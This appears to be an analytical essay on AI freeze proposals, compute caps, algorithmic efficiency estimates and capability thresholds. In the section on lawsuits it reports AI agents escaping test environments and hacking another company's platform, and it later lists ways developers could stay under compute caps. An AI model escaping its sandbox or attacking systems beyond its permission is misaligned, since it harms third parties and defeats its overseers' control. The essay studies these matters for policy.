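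### Taxes, deployment rules and income support

A government worried about jobs has other tools than a training cap, and most of them reach the models that firms already use.

| Measure | Affects use of existing models? | Public money | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training cap | No | Raises none | Firms keep adopting older models |
| Automation tax | Yes | Raises some | Telling AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them |
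| Deployment rule | Yes | Raises none | Blocks valuable uses along with marginal ones |
| Income support | No | Costs money | Identifying the people who need it |

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make the strongest claim for a tax. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but the loss from those workers' lower spending is spread across all firms. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for firms as a group. Better AI makes this worse in their model, which might seem to support a freeze, but the remedy they find is a Pigouvian tax, which charges each firm for the harm it does to others. Basic income, retraining, taxes on capital income and giving workers shares all fail to correct the excess automation.

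Policymakers would need to choose the timing and rate of a tax carefully. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that tax rates meant to share the gains have to change as AI becomes more productive. A tax on all AI use would also burden the occupations in which AI assists workers and employment is holding up.

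Deployment rules, such as requiring a person to make the final decision on a loan or a diagnosis, can protect particular jobs directly. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, wants workers, teachers, patients' carers and others affected by AI to decide where organisations use it and whether they use some kinds at all. Like a very high tax, a strict rule keeps the job but prevents even uses where AI does far better than a person, and it brings in no revenue.

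Income support compensates people who lose from automation without restricting it. Lehr and Restrepo find that governments would have no reason to tax the technology if they could direct money precisely to displaced workers. But they also cite an estimate that payments under the main US programme for workers displaced by trade rose by less than one cent for each dollar of income lost. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefits of their tax would cost about $20,000 for the average worker whose job is automated, and would require a total budget far larger than that programme's.

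Broader payments avoid the problem of identifying who lost a job to AI. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer found that workers would vote for a partial basic income funded by taxing capital more heavily than labour. Such taxes and payments suit someone mainly concerned with living standards better than a freeze does. Someone who values the work itself has more reason to want deployment rules, or both deployment rules and a freeze.

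### Other motives and the demands for a halt

Some people want AI to stop advancing so that schools, courts and legislatures, which change slowly, can adapt to a fixed set of abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks and says that society needs more time for public deliberation. But he wants developers to slow down and explicitly does not want them to halt. The need for time supports a freeze only if institutions could not keep up with slower progress either.

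A second reason is to prevent the concentration of power. MIRI's researchers include it among the dangers that a halt should prevent, and the AI Now Institute objects to the industry's influence over AI policy. A freeze would stop the leading companies from using better models to increase their power. It could also protect their position, because newcomers could not overtake them and they could keep selling the best existing models.

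A freeze might also appeal to people who doubt that regulators can judge which models are safe. MIRI notes that safety tests may not match real conditions or bring out everything a model can do, and that they often miss how it would behave in combination with other systems. Under a rule against all larger training runs, a company could not win an exception by presenting favourable test results.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, lists human economic obsolescence among its concerns. It calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders included job losses among his reasons when he called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. The moratorium would restrict the supply of computing power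 for training and everyday use, but would not limit what any single model could do.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, made the clearest demand for a freeze when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best at the time of filing. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI direct research into more capable systems.

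The nonprofits' reasons for seeking a freeze have little to do with jobs. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, then quotes the AI companies' own leaders on the risk of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, which range from self-improving AI to systems that can escape their developers' control but do not include replacing workers. The plaintiffs fear catastrophe, yet they ask for a freeze, which suggests they would not trust the companies to show that a more capable model was safe.

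The order they seek contains no compute threshold, so a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. The order would also set a separate limit for each company, so a company in fifth place could not catch up with the leader, and developers outside the lawsuit could overtake them all. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

State governments have asked for less than a full halt, with requests that would let progress continue under conditions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable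 models until it had more safeguards.

### What a freeze would give up

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei runs one of the companies that a freeze would restrict, but that does not affect the argument about rivals. A freeze that bound only some countries would let the others move ahead and gain any military and economic advantages that followed. An international freeze would avoid this if governments could enforce it.

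The economic cost could be large. If, for illustration, a freeze lowered annual growth by half a percentage point, output would be about 5% lower after ten years. Much of the benefit of AI would still arrive, because firms that had not yet adopted existing models could still do so. Particle.news cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that growth in US output per hour has risen to about 2.8% since 2023, an early sign of gains from new tools. In the earlier example, the economy would keep the benefits of 20 points of further automation and lose those of the 20 points that require better models.

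Medicine may depend more on progress at the frontier. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This forecast is optimistic, since new treatments also need laboratory work and clinical trials, which take time however good the models are. Exempting specialised medical models would save some of the gains, but not those that require a general model able to plan research across several fields. Even a temporary freeze could delay treatments until it was too late for some patients. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

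## Setting a limit that stops all gains

A government that chose a freeze despite these drawbacks would have to decide where to set its cap. Capping compute at the amount used for the best existing model would slow progress without stopping it, because better training methods get more out of the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put AI models on a single scale of capability and found the frontier rising by about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. At that rate, developers under such a cap could still have matched the 0.56-unit gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 roughly every two years.

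A freeze therefore needs a cap below the frontier. How far below depends on how fast methods improve and how long the cap has to last.

### How much compute the best models used

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed some information about Anthropic's on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

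The word "most" in McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and considers a case in which the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26. The statement also does not cover other developers.

It also doesn't cover models that Anthropic has trained but not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the best of these, from November 2026, scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2. Whoever drafts a freeze would have to decide whether such models count as existing. If they do, the starting point is a model whose compute nobody outside Anthropic knows. Otherwise, Anthropic already has a model that the freeze was supposed to prevent.

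Developers also differ in efficiency. Suppose one company needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the best model in the world and a rival could match it with 8 × 10^25. A cap between those two figures would let the rival overtake the leader. The starting point should therefore be the least compute anyone would need to match today's best model, and 10^26 is probably a high estimate. To get a better estimate, a government would have to make every leading developer disclose its compute figures.

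The disclosure also matters for reporting triggers. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, so a model trained with slightly less compute does not trigger reporting, however capable it is. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a trigger of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower trigger to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

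Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on the same day. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on the size of single runs would leave much of that compute use unrestricted.

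### Discounting for better methods

Let C be the compute that now produces a model as good as the best one, and let m be the factor by which better methods cut that requirement each year. After one year a developer needs C/m, after two years C/m², and so on. A cap that has to last t years can be no higher than

cap = C / m^t

The table below assumes C is 10^26 FLOP. The last column, calculated by rearranging the formula, shows when better methods would make the frontier reachable under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty.

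| Yearly efficiency gain (m) | Highest cap that lasts two years (FLOP) | How long a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

If methods improve threefold a year, a two-year freeze would still allow new models trained with three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the freeze would ban training runs that cost about $28,000, which would rule out nearly all training of general language models, at universities as well as companies.

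An error in m affects the cap far more than an error in C. If C were actually 3 × 10^25, each two-year cap would be about a third as high, and the 10^24 cap would last 3.1 years at a threefold gain or 1.9 years at a sixfold one. Raising m from 3 to 60 lowers the two-year cap by a factor of 400.

A government could also start with a cap at the frontier and lower it on a schedule. If methods improved sixfold a year, the cap would need to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. This would ban fewer runs in the early months but leave no margin for error. If methods improved faster than the schedule assumed, someone could pass the frontier almost immediately, whereas a cap set low from the start would have a margin for most of the time it was in force.

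### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ

The threefold figure, which MIRI used for its draft treaty, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pretraining. Anson Ho has since described the weaknesses of that work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

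Other estimates are close to the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. One of them is Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain per year. This agreement is less reassuring because the historical data stop in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length.

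The sixfold figure comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become useless for comparison once every new model gets nearly everything right, so Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They supposed that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how sharply scores change around that point. Fitting this equation to all the results gives each model one number for its capability.

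They then used Meta's Llama models to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute. Models in the same Llama family share methods and data, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Across three families, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among frontier models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 units a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

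This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, and found a gain of about ninefold. That estimate is more relevant to a freeze, because a freeze fails as soon as the most efficient developer passes the frontier.

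MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, instead measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far. The slopes imply that the compute needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages them.

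Each line runs through only a few models, and one line implies a gain of 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI treats as an outlier. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, lower than the title suggests, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Catching up is also easier than leading, partly because followers can distil the leader's model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute. Such savings help a developer approach the frontier with less compute but do much less to help it go further. A freeze only has to stop new models from exceeding the best one, so a sixtyfold discount is probably too severe. It would suit a government that also wanted to prevent imitations.

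At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. But a regulator can't hold data fixed, and better data may account for most of the savings in other estimates. Developers now filter their text heavily and use existing models to write more of it. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which covers all methods and data, including post-training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's cap would hold for two years if the gain is tenfold a year, and for about fourteen months if it is 50-fold.

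Even recent estimates may be too low for 2026. OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since early 2026 this loss had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025.

Multiplying m by seven as a result would be a mistake. In a LessWrong reply in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and made several larger runs in quick succession. A cap would have blocked the larger runs but not the research. 机器之心 also notes that OpenAI's progress on a general capability index has not sped up as much. But McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over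 more of the research on training methods. If so, any fixed value of m would become too low.

### Whether a cap would slow research

All these rates come from years when developers could use as much compute as they could buy. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Barnett tested this idea on past innovations. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper. Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute limits.

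A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design on which almost all current language models are built, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. That is 25,000 times less than MIRI's cap and 250 times less than the level at which its draft treaty would start monitoring. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some of these required many chips for a short time.

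The limits Barnett studied are also stricter than a cap on the compute used in a single training run. They restrict the total compute a researcher can use over some period, or the total number of chips a researcher can own. A cap on single runs would let a company make a thousand experimental runs just below the cap.

This may understate the effect of a cap, for several reasons. The papers report successful experiments but leave out the failures before them, and a method that works in a small model may still need a compute-intensive test in a large one. AI companies may also have made unpublished discoveries that took more compute. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs any significant training would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and MIRI's cap would start to restrict such work.

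However, researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully. Barnett suggests that strict caps could even push them towards methods that take little compute to develop and suit smaller models. Such methods would defeat a freeze because they would allow progress to continue under the caps.

### How much progress depends on scale

A cap could also slow progress if new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by removing improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

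Transformers replaced an older design, the LSTM. In a comparison of the two, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the run.

Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total saving in compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of data. Both changes save more at larger scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from these two older ones, which saved more as developers' compute budgets grew.

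Savings that grow with scale would help a freeze in two ways. Once runs stop growing, the extra savings that come with size would stop growing too. A cap far below the frontier would also remove some of the savings developers already have, since methods that work very well at 10^26 FLOP would help less at 10^24. The formula leaves out both effects because it applies the same m at every scale, so it may set the cap lower than necessary.

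However, the evidence is too limited to justify a much higher cap. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extend the trend across about five more orders of magnitude.

Recent progress also fits the theory poorly. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely cause. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the effect is small over short periods. In its hypothetical example, a company uses 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company's old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so its methods seem to have improved about threefold. If the company had used 10^25 in both years, the measured gain would have been 2.5-fold. Using 2.5 instead of 3 in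 the discount formula raises a two-year cap from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25, which is a small change compared with the disagreement over m.

### Restricting research

If a cap does little to slow research, a government can either keep lowering the cap or restrict the research directly. Lowering the cap becomes more burdensome each year. If gains are sixfold a year, a freeze that began at 10^26 FLOP would need a cap of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP after five years, which would ban runs costing about $13,000.

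MIRI's draft treaty restricts research for this reason. If these restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a cap of 10^24 would last 6.6 years instead of 2.6. Nobody knows whether they would slow gains that much, but Barnett also concludes that slowing the improvement of methods probably requires legal measures alongside compute caps.

The rules would restrict much of ordinary science. When half of the important experiments fit on eight chips, inspectors can't find them by watching data centres, so a government would have to control what researchers study, publish and share. It would also struggle to separate forbidden research from the work on particular applications that the draft allows. The Transformer, the most important invention in the field, came out of research on machine translation, so a rule that permitted such research in 2017 would have permitted its invention.

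Better methods also make permitted models cheaper, including small ones for hospitals and laboratories, and a ban would prevent those savings. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but thinks some delay is probably worth it for safety. A government that wanted a freeze to protect jobs would have a weaker case for policing research, because it could slow automation with taxes or deployment rules instead.

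### Gains without a large training run

Even if a cap were perfectly enforced, people could still get more out of existing models, for example by training them further. Developers made early reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning to existing models. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, these did as well on science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about ten times the compute. Similarly, Kaplan's figures show that three successive Claude Sonnet models at Anthropic grew more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss.

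A cap on single runs does not stop further training of existing models, because a developer can split the training into small runs. If the cap applies to all the compute a model has ever received, every frontier model is already over the limit and any further training is illegal. That rule suits a freeze, but it would also stop developers from correcting a dangerous flaw in an old model, so it would need an exception for repairs. People could still break the rule by training models with public parameters on clusters too small for inspectors to find easily.

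MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would weaken over time, like any fixed limit. DeepSeek used about seven times that much compute to train R1 from V3. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training becomes three times as efficient each year, though Epoch AI notes that the company gave no reasoning for this estimate. At that rate, training that achieves the same result would fit under the limit after about 1.8 years.

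Developers can also use more compute for inference, which a training cap does not limit. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it usually does better when it can write more. In the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, roughly 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%.

Repeated attempts also help when software can check the answers, as it can for many programs and formal proofs. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

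A freeze might even make inference cheaper, because developers would have no large training runs to use their chips for. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters could therefore, in principle, produce 500 trillion tokens with the 10^26 FLOP that a company would have used for one training run. That is more than thirty times the number of tokens DeepSeek trained V3 on.

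The remaining gains come from the software around a model. Without any more training, a developer can give an old model a search engine, a place to run code, a memory of earlier work, or a program that divides a large job among many copies of it. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend heavily on the instructions a model receives, the software around it and the compute it may use to answer, so the same model can look much more capable a year after its release.

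Better tools for old models could defeat the purpose of a freeze on new models meant to protect jobs, even if everyone obeyed the cap and nobody trained a better model. An employer choosing between a person and an AI system compares the person with the whole system, including its tools.

The order the four nonprofits want from the San Francisco court would go further, because it covers deploying more capable systems as well as developing them, so a judge could apply it to an old model with new tools. A government that also restricted deployment would need to approve product updates or ration the chips available for inference. Either would mean regulating how people use AI as well as how companies train it.

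## Setting a limit that stops only dangerous systems

A compute limit meant to stop only dangerous systems can ignore most of the capability gains that would defeat a freeze on AI progress. If new tools make an old model better at drafting contracts, for example, a regulator enforcing this limit has no reason to object. But the regulator has to decide which abilities are unacceptable, then estimate the least compute that could produce them.

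### Which abilities are unacceptable

Most proposals focus on the same few dangerous capabilities: superintelligence, autonomous AI research, help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, and large-scale hacking. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers them with one definition. A system is "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help someone develop a system that could, or be modified to do either.

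The part about modification makes the definition much broader. A model with public parameters that refuses every request about weapons could still count as dangerous, because someone could train it to stop refusing.

Automated research counts as a danger because it could lead to the others, but it is a matter of degree. AI companies already use models for some of their research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publishing how much of it AI performs. Someone would still have to decide what share is too much. Help with weapons is also a matter of degree. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun saying they can't rule out that their models substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

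Proposals differ on who should decide. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes letting an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when they judge the risk unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test models.

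Whoever decides whether a system is dangerous will often lack good evidence, so the burden of proof matters. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A model that nobody knows how to test would be legal under the first rule but not the second.

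### One number for several dangers

Each of these abilities may begin at a different amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally looks for molecules with low toxicity. When its users set it to look for high toxicity instead, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates within six hours, including known agents and new compounds that might be even deadlier. Making such a substance is much harder than finding its formula, but a specialised model that can find the formula needs far less training compute than a leading chatbot.

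Suppose, with invented figures, that a biology model becomes dangerous at 10^22 FLOP, a general model becomes dangerous at hacking at 10^26, and automating AI research takes 10^27. A cap of 5 × 10^25 would prevent the dangerous hacking and the automated research, but not the dangerous biology model. A cap low enough to prevent all three would ban most other AI training.

President Biden's executive order dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A training cap could also set a lower limit for these models, but inspectors would then have to check what data a developer used as well as how much compute, and regulators would have to decide how much biological data a mixed dataset must contain for the lower limit to apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also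 warns that some specialised models may need so little compute that no threshold is practical.

### From compute to loss

For general models, forecasts usually start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts how larger ones will turn out. A common version predicts pretraining loss:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 give a loss of about 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26, if compute is divided between parameters and tokens in the best way.

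Formulas like this have held over many orders of magnitude, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.80 whether a model could break into a power company's network. As MIRI points out, the loss figure is meaningless until someone connects it to real abilities, and the connection is weak enough that Anthropic's Sonnet models could improve while their loss stayed almost constant.

### The indistinguishability method

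In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed one way to make the connection. (Matthew Barnett is not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) They imagine a judge who reads a text piece by piece and tries to tell whether an expert or a model wrote it. The more text the judge needs, the better the imitation. If a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves, more than almost any game lasts, to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program would probably play about as well as a grandmaster.

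The gap between a model's loss and E measures how much evidence each token gives the judge. For a judge who stops at 90% confidence, a simplified version of their result is

tokens needed ≈ s × ln(9) / (loss − E)

where s is how many times slower a human judge is than a perfect one. At 10^25 FLOP the gap is about 0.155, so a perfect judge would need about 14 tokens and a human fifty times slower would need about 700. A forecaster who thinks dangerous work requires convincing text the length of a scientific paper can put that length into the formula and solve for compute.

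The answer depends on guesses for s, which staff at Epoch AI put at roughly 10 to 290, and for the necessary length, which they put at roughly 3,000 to 142,000 tokens. The gap shrinks by only 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, so a tenfold error in either guess changes the estimated compute by a factor of about three million. Part of the resulting distribution fell below 10^25 FLOP, an amount developers had already used. Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct for this but found no principled way to do it.

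The method is also poorly suited to setting a cap, because it estimates an amount of compute that would be enough, not the minimum needed. A Go program can play superbly without playing like a human, so matching human ability may take less compute than imitating human behavior. Sempere, who reviewed the paper, stresses that the result is therefore an upper bound, and that it holds only if the scaling laws continue. If the method gave 10^34 FLOP, a regulator would learn that a cap of 10^35 was too high, but not whether a cap of 10^26 was low enough to be safe.

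### Predicting test scores

Another approach skips loss and predicts scores on benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple and found that, after an adjustment for lucky guesses, scores on twelve benchmarks followed

−ln(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute and each benchmark has its own A and α. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. They argue that predicting loss first and then converting it into a score is less accurate, because the errors of the two steps compound.

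Small errors matter more when the forecast has to reach further. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test at 10^22 FLOP and 30% at 10^23, and regulators consider 60% dangerous. The formula predicts a score of 60% at about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second score had been 33%, the prediction would have been about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh as much.

The largest run in the Apple experiments used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,500 times less than 10^26, and the forecasts assume that the mix of training data stays the same. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula without scores within five points of chance, which were too noisy. This seriously limits its use for predicting danger, because until models begin to show a dangerous ability, all their scores on it are close to chance and can't be used to fit the formula.

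A regulator would also need to know which test scores indicate that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's view that failing a test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing is weaker evidence that it is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could produce a bioweapon with a model's help.

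Combining many benchmarks into one score makes trends easier to see but can hide what a model is unusually good or bad at. Some Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than predicted from the general capability scale built by Ho and colleagues. A regulator watching only the general score might miss a model that is unusually good at hacking.

### Working back from Claude Mythos Preview

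A regulator could wait for a dangerous model and see how much compute it took, instead of predicting when danger will begin. The best recent case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 report on the model that it had decided against a general release because of a large increase in capabilities. It gave access to a limited set of partners, who used the model to find and fix software weaknesses.

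Whether the model was unacceptably dangerous is open to dispute. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's judgement of what it could safely release therefore depended on safeguards as well as ability.

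Anthropic hasn't published the compute for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of around 10^27 FLOP by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who based it on the company's total supply of compute. Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Mythos could be an exception.

Even an exact figure for a dangerous model's training compute would give only an upper bound on the compute needed to build one. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is dangerous, a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous one with a tenth as much. A finding that a model is safe is even less informative for a regulator, because tests can miss some of what the model can do.

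### How better methods undo a forecast

All these forecasts assume that methods and data stay the same, but both have been improving quickly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Combined with their estimate of how much compute adds to capability, this implies that with ten times as much training compute, AI can complete tasks about four times as long.

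Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a person a working day, and a regulator thinks AI becomes dangerous when it can complete research that takes a person a month. With today's methods, reaching that level would take about 140 times as much compute, so a cap at 50 times today's compute would prevent it. But if methods improve sixfold a year, after one year developers will need only about 23 times today's compute (140 / 6), and the cap will be too high even if the forecast was correct when it was made.

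MIRI thinks solid predictions might be possible during a halt, if restrictions on research had nearly stopped progress in methods and data. Such predictions would help a regulator decide whether to adjust an existing limit, but not where to set the first one.

### Harmless models caught and dangerous ones missed

A cap based on a poor forecast can ban models that would have been harmless or allow models that are dangerous.

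On present evidence, MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop many systems that aren't dangerous. A developer could not legally train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, though MIRI doesn't think even the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense.

Dangerous models can escape a cap because they are specialised, like MegaSyn, or because developers have learned to build capable models with less compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the model size needed for competitive benchmark scores had fallen as much as tenfold in a year. It also simulated the computing needs of several harmful social campaigns and found that ordinary consumer hardware could handle many of them. These harms are real but much less severe than the catastrophes that danger-only caps are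 meant to prevent. Smaller models also don't necessarily take less compute to train, because developers can train them on very large amounts of data.

The larger worry is that a developer could deliberately stay under the cap. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference.

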